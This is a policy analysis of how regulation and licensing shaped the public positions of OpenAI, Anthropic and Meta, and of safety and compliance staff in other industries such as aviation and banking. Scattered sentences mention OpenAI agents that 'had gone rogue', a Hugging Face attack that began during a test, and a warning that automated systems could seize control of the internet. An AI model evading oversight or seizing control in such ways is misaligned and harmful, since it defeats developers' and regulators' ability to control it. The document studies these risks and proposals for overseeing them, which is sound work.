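In most of these cases, legal status depended on an organisation's beliefs, membership or speech. Developers don't have to report any of these under current AI registration rules, and New York must accept a complete form whatever a company's executives believe about AI's risks. The cases therefore give almost no reason to think that registration alone would change what a developer promises or says.

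They are more relevant to other rules, as the table shows.

| Case | What the authority cared about | Closest rule for AI developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Communists | Loyalty to the new political order | Proposed federal charter | The charter's conditions concern governance and safety |
| Latter-day Saints | Ending a religious practice | Licence with conditions on conduct | A safety regulator would want safety work to continue |
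| American unions | Officers' beliefs and party membership | None | No AI law asks about executives' beliefs |
| American charities | The amount of lobbying | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | SB 53 restricts false claims and leaves lobbying alone |
| Canadian charities | Political activity, checked by selective audits | Supervision under a discretionary licence | Developers have far more money and legal help |
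| Islamist parties | Acceptance of the electoral system | Proposed federal charter | Developers already accept the state's authority |

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might make some executives more cautious, because they can't be certain how a court would interpret it. Research on charities suggests the effect would be fairly small for large developers. Berry found that the biggest American charities understood the lobbying law well enough not to fear it. In Canada, larger charities were somewhat less likely to report harm than smaller ones with the same level of political activity. Frontier developers have large legal departments, so they are unlikely to fall silent because they misunderstand the rules.

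A discretionary licence would be more worrying, because legal advice offers little protection against an official who can refuse an application for unstated reasons. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal would give politicians the most discretion, because Congress would vote on each large developer. The outline doesn't make approval depend on an executive's opinions, but members of Congress could vote against a company whose public warnings or criticism they disliked.

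Utah's experience supports the prediction that an organisation will be most accommodating while its application is pending. A developer with a ten-year charter might speak freely for most of that time and grow cautious as renewal approached. If the authority could revoke the charter at any moment, the developer would probably stay cautious for longer.

A licensed developer would not necessarily become weaker on safety, because organisations that moderate their positions move towards what the authority wants. An authority concerned about catastrophic risks would presumably want more testing and stronger safeguards, and a developer eager for its approval might promise more than it would have voluntarily. The developer would be more likely to promise less if officials cared mainly about rapid development or regarded public warnings about AI as a nuisance.

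A developer could change its stated position without changing its conduct, whatever the licensing authority wanted. The Latter-day Saints' leaders gained an amnesty and statehood with a declaration that they interpreted narrowly for 14 years. A licensing authority could make the same mistake as the federal government if it relied on developers' written promises. The risk is greater because training and testing take place inside the companies, so inspectors would need to see the tests themselves.

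The evidence on departures is harder to apply to AI developers. People join a church or a communist party largely because they share its beliefs, while many employees of an AI developer are there for the pay or the technical work. Safety researchers may be more like party members, but leaving could cost them a high salary and valuable shares. They would also find it harder to continue their work independently than a small community practising plural marriage without its church's approval, because training a frontier model takes enormous sums of money. They could still test other companies' models or advise a government.

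A developer could also change without anyone resigning. Under the Taft-Hartley Act, unions could satisfy the government by choosing different officers, even if nobody's views had changed. A developer that wanted a licence could likewise promote executives whom officials found agreeable and pass over more outspoken colleagues. Its framework would stay the same and its safety staff might all remain, but the people most willing to object to a release would have less influence over it.

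## Whether AI developers changed their public positions under regulation

Parties, unions and charities often spoke more cautiously when a government could withhold something they needed. We can check for a similar pattern among AI developers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have testified, written to officials and proposed laws since 2023, while what they needed from government changed several times. It helps to separate their statements about the danger of AI from their statements about rules. A company can consider AI extremely dangerous and still oppose a particular bill, or say little about the danger while supporting a rule that burdens its rivals.

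### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for a strict licensing agency. It would have licensed the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), and The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) quotes him saying that it should be able to "take that license away". He also wanted tests before release.

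Six days later, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields within ten years. They suggested an international body that could inspect AI systems and a collective agreement to limit how fast capabilities grew, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

OpenAI risked little by making these proposals, because Congress was not close to passing such a law. The company was less supportive of rules that might soon apply to it. The same month, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release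 would be "disastrous", almost the opposite of his position two years earlier.

By then OpenAI wanted help from a new administration that favoured rapid development. In *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, Nguyen describes the company's submission to the White House as a wish list that included looser copyright restrictions, trade policies to help export American AI and freedom from state laws.

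In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal testing body, so under this proposal it could have satisfied the state law with commitments it had made elsewhere.

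In his letter, Lehane mentions safety reviews and national security but describes no specific danger from OpenAI's own models. He compares AI development to the Space Race and warns that state rules could help Chinese companies. A lobbying letter has a different purpose from testimony, so the contrast with the 2023 testimony proves little by itself. Still, before any American law on frontier AI was in force, OpenAI had become quieter about the danger and less willing to accept strict rules.

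### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a public purpose, to make it easier to raise money. Because a charity controlled that arm, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop the change. For a few months, they had discretion over a frontier developer much like a licensing authority's.

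In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, on several conditions. The charity that controls OpenAI would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards and halt a model's release.

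In this case, the officials' discretion produced firmer safety commitments. Some of the conditions preserved existing arrangements, such as the committee's power to delay releases, which it had held since 2024. But OpenAI had planned to end the charity's control, and it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. The conditions did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test.

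The restructuring also partly tests whether companies fall silent while they await a decision. Lehane sent his letter 11 weeks before Bonta agreed to the restructuring, so OpenAI was openly trying to weaken a California bill while it needed a California official's consent. However, Bonta had not written the bill, and voters elect him separately from the governor. The letter was also very polite and began by thanking Newsom for supporting the technology sector. OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against a general fear of disagreeing with the state, but weaker evidence of whether the company would have criticised Bonta himself.

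### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

OpenAI changed its position again in June 2026. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal framework that would build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The company called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on similar rules and Congress later makes them national. A year earlier, it had described state rules mainly as a "patchwork" that could slow innovation.

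In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to adopt stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The company had lobbied against the same law the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

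The request may have helped OpenAI commercially. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could become a "moat" protecting established developers, although he thought they might also be necessary. Since SB 53 exempts small start-ups from its heaviest duties, any such barrier would mostly affect companies that had just grown large enough to face those duties.

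On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI systems that speed up AI research require "more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident-reporting rules. He also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason.

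Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the announcement to incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue. Both explanations could be true. The June blueprint came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain why OpenAI returned to supporting federal rules, but it probably explains why OpenAI specifically requested monitoring during tests.

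Even after this change, OpenAI was asking for less regulation than in 2023, though it was at least as outspoken about danger. Lehane wanted governments to help decide when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. He also wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems.

### Anthropic's move towards stronger powers

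Anthropic, by contrast, started from a more cautious position on regulation and became more favourable to it. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, mainly by removing the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. He did not formally endorse it.

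Anthropic later became more critical of SB 1047. When it backed SB 53 in September 2025, it praised the new bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. SB 1047 had already failed by then, so criticising it carried little risk and made SB 53 look moderate.

Anthropic had opposed the federal government's preferred approach. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of President Trump's main legislative package, Amodei argued against the ban and for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He cited worrying results from tests of several companies' models and compared such tests to wind tunnel trials for aircraft.

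A year later, Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which would require independent evaluation and fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. It would also give the government some way to block dangerous models. The company was unsure how best to do this and offered several options. Under the broadest, an agency could act if:

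- a developer had not completed or published the required reports
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove

Anthropic also listed ways to restrain such an agency. Legislators could require the agency to go to court, forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, or bar it from treating a developer worse for reasons unrelated to the developer's models. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, which gave it a recent reason to want the last protection.

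### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill. A spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic said it wanted more than disclosure because AI was progressing so quickly. In a separate statement about a political donation, it argued that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims and stop models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

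The draft gives the government less power than the broadest option in the June framework. The table compares the two. Its information on the draft comes from law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

| | June framework, broadest option | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could act | Missing reports, inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Only if a catastrophe by roughly SB 53's measure (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) is foreseeable and imminent |
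| Who could halt a model | A government agency | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal agencies | Not addressed | Barred from halting a model |
| State laws | Override only if the federal rules are rigorous | Override of some rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not stop a model that seemed likely to cause $900 million in damage but no deaths or serious injuries. It also could not stop a model merely because the developer had refused to give evaluators adequate access to it.

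Yeni Şafak oversimplifies a little in reporting that the override contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic's June framework accepted a narrow override in roughly these areas, provided that the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The draft's power to block models appears to fall short of that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the House.

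Anthropic had a strong interest in the judge's role. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald (2026). Duncan (2026) reported that the government gave no official explanation. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access the next day.

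The draft would probably have made such an order much harder to issue, because the department would have needed a judge's approval and evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Going to court was one of several options in June but the only one by October. The suspension may well have persuaded Anthropic to narrow its proposal. If so, the arbitrary use of one power made a developer less willing to support a second, but did not lead it to deny the danger the second was meant to address.

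### The dispute with the Pentagon

Government contracts provide the best evidence of how a developer behaves when officials can take something valuable from it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract excluded the use of Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude.

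On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

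Officials carried out the first two threats. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

Anthropic kept both exceptions and went to court, but it softened its tone. Newspapers had obtained an angry internal message that Amodei wrote on the day of the ban. On 5 March, he apologised for it in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the department than differences. He also offered to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* calls this "groveling". A chief executive might apologise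 for an intemperate message in any negotiation. Still, the episode fits the prediction that companies become more polite towards officials they depend on, but not the prediction that they give way on substance.

Two courts disagreed about the government's motive. In August, a federal judge in California found that one of the two supply chain designations was illegal and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

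On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different statute. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal to change its contract terms caused the designation. It noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

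The dispute matters for licensing whichever court is right. Officials punished a developer for its speech if the California judge is right, or for keeping a safeguard if the appeals court is right. Punishing a developer for keeping a safeguard could discourage safety commitments more directly. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials made this argument, warning that no company could keep its promise to develop products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

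Anthropic could afford to refuse the department's terms. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. A smaller developer, or one that earned most of its revenue from the government, might have accepted. A licence would also have been harder to give up than a contract, because a company that loses one customer can still sell to other customers.

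Two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic had dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause development because competitors might not pause too. The refusal upheld a different promise, which Anthropic had the power to keep, even though a competitor was ready to take the business.

### Meta and the White House accord

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of binding rules among the three companies. When it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta could expect closer questions from the European Commission about its compliance with the AI Act because it had refused, but it still criticised the regulator shortly before the Act's duties began to apply. Like Anthropic's refusal, this is evidence against the idea that dependence on an authority silences large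 companies, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone and had no power to refuse Meta a licence.

On 29 September 2026, Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The EU code was also voluntary, but signing it had consequences that signing the accord did not, because the Commission uses the code to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

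The accord is weak evidence of what any single company believes. The President asked for it and the most prominent developers all agreed, so refusing would have been awkward for any of the six. Anthropic also signed only four days after the appeals court ruled against it, while it still hoped to regain the Pentagon's business.

### Starker warnings in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, company leaders gave some of their strongest warnings so far about the danger of AI. By then, SB 53 had been in force for nine months, New York and Illinois had passed their laws, and the EU had begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. This suggests that the new laws had not made company leaders more cautious about describing the danger.

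In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to Yeni Şafak, Amodei also warned that automated systems could seize control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months if development went unchecked. Three days before the essay, Lehane had written that OpenAI would slow or stop development when it could not make a system safe enough.

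These leaders contradicted the President, who had dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". Anthropic had the most to fear because the administration had already banned it from Pentagon work and briefly forced its best models offline.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The disagreement may partly reflect the companies' positions in the market. A slowdown that applies to everyone harms a leading developer relatively little, because its rivals cannot catch up, but does much more harm to one that is behind. Calls for a joint slowdown are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's decision in November to delay its own training.

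### Explaining the changes

The table sets the main statements beside what each company stood to gain or lose.

| Date | Developer | On the danger | On rules | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Serious warnings | Licences that an agency could withdraw | Little, with no federal law close |
| March to August 2025 | OpenAI | Quieter | Federal rules in place of state ones | White House support, approval to restructure |
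| June to September 2025 | Anthropic | Serious warnings | Transparency laws, no ban on state laws | Good relations with the White House |
| July 2025 | Meta | Little emphasis | Refused the EU code | Closer attention from the Commission |
| February to March 2026 | Anthropic | Warned about two military uses | Refused the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and contractors' business |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Serious warnings | Power to block models, several options | Lawsuits against the Pentagon |
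| September 2026 | OpenAI | Stronger warnings | Mandatory tests, assessments and reports | Reputation after the Hugging Face attack |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Stronger warnings | Blocking only through a judge | Protection from another suspension |

OpenAI was quietest about the danger in 2025, before the state laws took effect, and became more outspoken afterward. Critics of regulation would expect the opposite. The laws may have slightly encouraged frankness, because a false reassurance seems more likely to break SB 53's ban on misleading statements than a sincere warning is.

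But other things changed besides the laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI risks. More capable models and real incidents gave developers more to warn about, and their warnings became less likely to annoy the government.

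OpenAI's statements about the dangers of AI have followed the government's level of concern fairly closely. The company gave serious warnings in 2023, when the White House was worried about AI, said less in 2025, when a new administration was not, and spoke up again in 2026 as officials' views shifted. OpenAI seems to have moderated its statements to match the government's preferences, without a licence or any other formal requirement. Anthropic fits this pattern poorly, since it kept warning throughout 2025 and lost government business in 2026. The pattern also does not explain why both companies called for slower development in September, when the President still opposed it.

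Each company's positions on rules followed its interests more closely. OpenAI supported licensing when it was a distant prospect, opposed state bills when they were about to apply to it, and accepted state laws once it had to comply with them. Anthropic asked for a power to block models, then proposed a version that would have protected it from the kind of order it had just received. Both companies could make these changes without changing their minds about how dangerous AI was, so a developer's support for or opposition to a bill is a poor measure of how seriously it takes the risks.

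## What regulation did to safety and compliance staff in other industries

Other industries have a longer record than AI of how regulation affects who works on safety. Critics expect regulation to drive safety researchers out or overload them with paperwork. Studies of American employers and privacy officers mostly found that regulation created more specialist jobs, although it also changed what specialists did. At Boeing, specialists had legal authority but struggled to use it.

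None of these studies tracked whether a company's existing specialists resigned when a new law took effect, so they test the critics' prediction only indirectly.

### Vague laws and new specialists

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not define discrimination. A workplace safety law followed in 1970 and a pensions law in 1974. None of these laws required employers to set up specialist offices, but many employers did.

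The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered an explanation in a 1992 article. The law's vague wording left organisations to work out what it meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to the summary of her argument in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. An equal opportunity office was a visible sign that an employer was trying to comply, whether or not the office changed who got hired. Edelman found that the average affirmative action office had fewer than two employees in a company and more than seven in a public agency, according to Dobbin and Sutton's *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998).

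In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman studied the personnel practices of 52 organisations. She concluded that civil rights law had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which threatened organisations without fair procedures.

Dobbin and Sutton studied how far specialist offices spread by asking 620 employers when they had created various offices. The employers were public, private and nonprofit organizations in California, New Jersey and Virginia, each with at least 50 employees. Dobbin and Sutton received 300 completed questionnaires and used 279, which covered 1955 to 1985.

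Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share of surveyed employers with a health and safety office doubled to more than 30%. The share with a personnel office doubled to 70%, and the share with an equal opportunity office or officer rose from almost none before 1968 to 40%. By comparison, labour relations offices, which no major new law affected in those years, showed no general rise. Employers with personnel offices were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares may have been lower.

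The timing for safety offices is less clear. Controlling for employers' size, age, industry and other differences, Dobbin and Sutton found no significant rise in the creation of safety offices in the decade after the 1970 safety law. The rise came after 1980, when the Reagan administration was cutting inspections. Dobbin and Sutton argue that managers had by then persuaded executives that the offices made business sense, for example by preventing accidents that could hurt the share price. A slow response to the original law could also explain part of the delay.

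Dobbin and Sutton cite a 1978 study of the chemical and aerospace industries, which found that the typical company had created or enlarged a safety department because of the law. Safety staff at many companies agreed that the law had given them more status and credibility, though they were judging their own importance.

Some of the new work was legal. Joseph Rees found that by the mid-1980s executives had hired safety experts to follow court decisions and educate inspectors. An engineer who guided an inspector around a plant might point out major safety improvements and steer attention away from minor violations. Critics fear that AI researchers will end up doing similar work. But these companies hired new people to do it, so their existing engineers may have kept doing the same work as before.

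The specialists also outlasted strict enforcement. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, explain that equal opportunity specialists had become a constituency inside companies, which helped their programmes survive the Reagan cuts. But Dobbin and Sutton cite evidence that some employers cut affirmative action programmes and raided pension funds once enforcement weakened, which a count of offices alone would not show.

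SB 53 is similarly open-ended, so this evidence suggests it will increase demand for people who can interpret it. However, most employers had no equal opportunity staff to lose in 1964, whereas frontier developers already had safety researchers when SB 53 took effect.

### Which specialists changed outcomes

Adding specialists improves safety only if they change what the company does. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested whether programmes meant to bring more women and Black employees into management had that effect. They combined companies' yearly workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted seven kinds of programme. About 67% of the workplaces they approached took part, and the final data covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002.

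The analysis compared each workplace in years with and without a programme, allowing for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. The table shows the change in the odds that a manager came from each group. These odds are the number of managers from that group divided by the number of all other managers. A dash marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
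|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity ratings for managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

Only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. Both made particular people responsible for results, while training and ratings were meant to change how every manager behaved. Training worked better for white women when the workplace had a diversity plan, committee or staff.

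The gains were small in absolute terms. A diversity committee raised Black women's share of managers from 1.4% to 1.8% in the average workplace that set one up.

Enforcement mattered more than being covered by the law. Federal contractors had to follow affirmative action rules, but becoming a contractor did not by itself raise the odds for any of the three groups. After a government compliance review, the odds rose about 8% for white women and for Black men. After discrimination lawsuits, the odds rose for all three groups.

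Companies did not usually choose the most effective programmes. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, but only 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. If AI developers behave similarly, they may respond to a vague duty with training courses and written policies before they give anyone the authority to delay a release.

The workplaces chose their own programmes, so those that appointed diversity staff may have been changing for other reasons. Kalev and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme, which makes this explanation less likely. They also cite an earlier study by Edelman and Petterson, which found that equal opportunity departments increased diversity indirectly, by expanding recruitment programmes.

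The lesson applies only partly to AI because a safety team's results are harder to measure. Anyone could see from a company's yearly figures whether its diversity committee was achieving something, but a safety team that prevents a disaster leaves no such record. An executive would therefore find it easier to appoint a safety team and then ignore it.

### Privacy officers under different laws

The employment studies covered only American law, which tends to be open-ended. Dobbin and Sutton contrast it with French law, which required employers to reserve 3% of jobs for disabled people, while American law vaguely banned discrimination against them. French companies had less to interpret, and until recently they had not developed the internal legal codes common in American companies.

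Privacy officers are a closer comparison. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They extended the research to other countries in *Privacy in Europe* (2013) and a later book. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they had also spoken to privacy officers in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and to engineers and regulators.

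Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with critics that American privacy law, as written, was weak and confusing. Yet the leading American privacy officers often held senior positions and influenced business decisions. The Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without listing them all in advance, so companies needed someone who could predict what regulators and customers would object to. Officers in France and Spain, where the rules put more weight on set procedures and filings, tended to have narrower jobs focused on compliance.

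Privacy officers were also influential in Germany, even though its privacy law was detailed. The law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, gave that officer direct access to top management and protected their independence. Detailed law can therefore strengthen specialists if some of its provisions concern their position.

The American interviews probably overstate how much influence privacy officers usually had, since an officer whom executives ignored was unlikely to become known as an industry leader. Officers who influence executives may also have little effect on the people who build products. Waldman (2018), whose research builds on these interviews, argues that privacy has to be a priority for the engineers who do the design work. An AI developer could have the same problem if its chief safety officer impressed regulators but rarely spoke to the teams training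 its models.

### Boeing's representatives

Boeing had specialists whose approval carried legal weight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every component, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes this practice as nearly universal in manufacturing.

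The arrangement at Boeing worked roughly as follows:

1. The FAA authorised Boeing to run a certification unit.
2. Boeing chose employees to serve in it as authorised representatives.
3. The representatives checked designs and test results against the FAA's rules and could approve them on its behalf.
4. The FAA supervised the unit and kept some decisions for itself.

The representatives acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such employees itself, and they had dealt directly with FAA engineers.

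Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and, in its September 2020 report, blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and weak supervision by the FAA.

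According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that several of Boeing's representatives had not passed on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes. Boeing had a specialist who noticed a problem, so a shortage of expertise does not explain this failure.

Boeing also surveyed its representatives in 2016, the year before the MAX entered service. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses the survey in its chapter on production pressure. A substantial minority of respondents felt they had faced undue pressure, and some worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show that pressure caused any particular flaw in the MAX. But Boeing collected the answers before either crash, so respondents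 could not have been citing pressure to explain the crashes.

The FAA's own specialists had similar trouble. FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In a separate survey, FAA employees said they believed their managers cared more about helping the aviation industry achieve its goals. Moving Boeing's representatives onto the government payroll might therefore have achieved little unless FAA managers had also been willing to support them.

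Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Thomas (2020), in *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?*, objects that it relies heavily on articles by general reporters who may not understand aviation. This is a reason for caution about some of the report's technical claims, but it is less of a problem for the survey, which came from Boeing.

In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a role in approving new representatives and barred company managers from interfering with their work. If an AI licensing authority had too few experts to test frontier models, it would probably have to rely on developers' employees. It would then face the same choice as the FAA about whether developers could pick them.

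### Movement between banks and their regulators

Many of the best candidates for a regulator's expert jobs work at the companies it regulates. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines how staff moved between regulators and industry in American banking. It uses the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former regulators who had posted their CVs on a professional networking site, including staff of the Federal Reserve Banks, other federal agencies and state regulators. People who post CVs may change jobs more often than their colleagues, so the data are more reliable for changes in the rate of movement than for the rate itself.

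Cochrane (2014) read one of the study's charts as showing that about a tenth of the people in the sample moved between regulators and the industry each year. More people left regulators for private jobs during economic booms, so regulators gained staff overall in downturns.

Lucca and colleagues used differences between states to test two explanations for why officials leave regulation. In the "quid pro quo" explanation, officials go easy on banks in the hope of a well-paid job later, so fewer should move to the industry when enforcement is strict. In the "regulatory schooling" explanation, strict and complicated rules make an official's knowledge more valuable to banks, so more officials should move.

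The study's abstract reports that more people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense, although significantly fewer moved out than in. This fits schooling better than quid pro quo, but it doesn't rule out favours in individual cases. Schooling also carries a risk, because officials could gain from making rules more complicated than they need to be.

These results suggest that strict enforcement increases demand for companies' specialists, because regulators recruit more people and banks want employees who understand the regulator. The study followed only people who had worked as regulators at some point, so it cannot show whether banks ended up with more or fewer risk specialists overall.

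Regulators found it increasingly hard to keep their staff. Of those who started working in regulation in 1988, 12% left within three years, compared with 36% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. More educated employees tended to leave sooner.

Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the 2008 financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. Such a ban would remove one reason for regulators to be lenient. Lucca and colleagues warned that restricting such moves could make it even harder for regulators to attract and keep talented people. A time-limited ban on working for a company the official had personally supervised might be a reasonable compromise, but their study did not test one.

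The problem would be worse in AI because far fewer people have the relevant skills. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and 800 of them work for developers. If regulators, auditors and outside evaluators hired 100 of the 800, developers would lose an eighth of their experts until they trained replacements. Even a modest public agency could noticeably shrink developers' safety teams.

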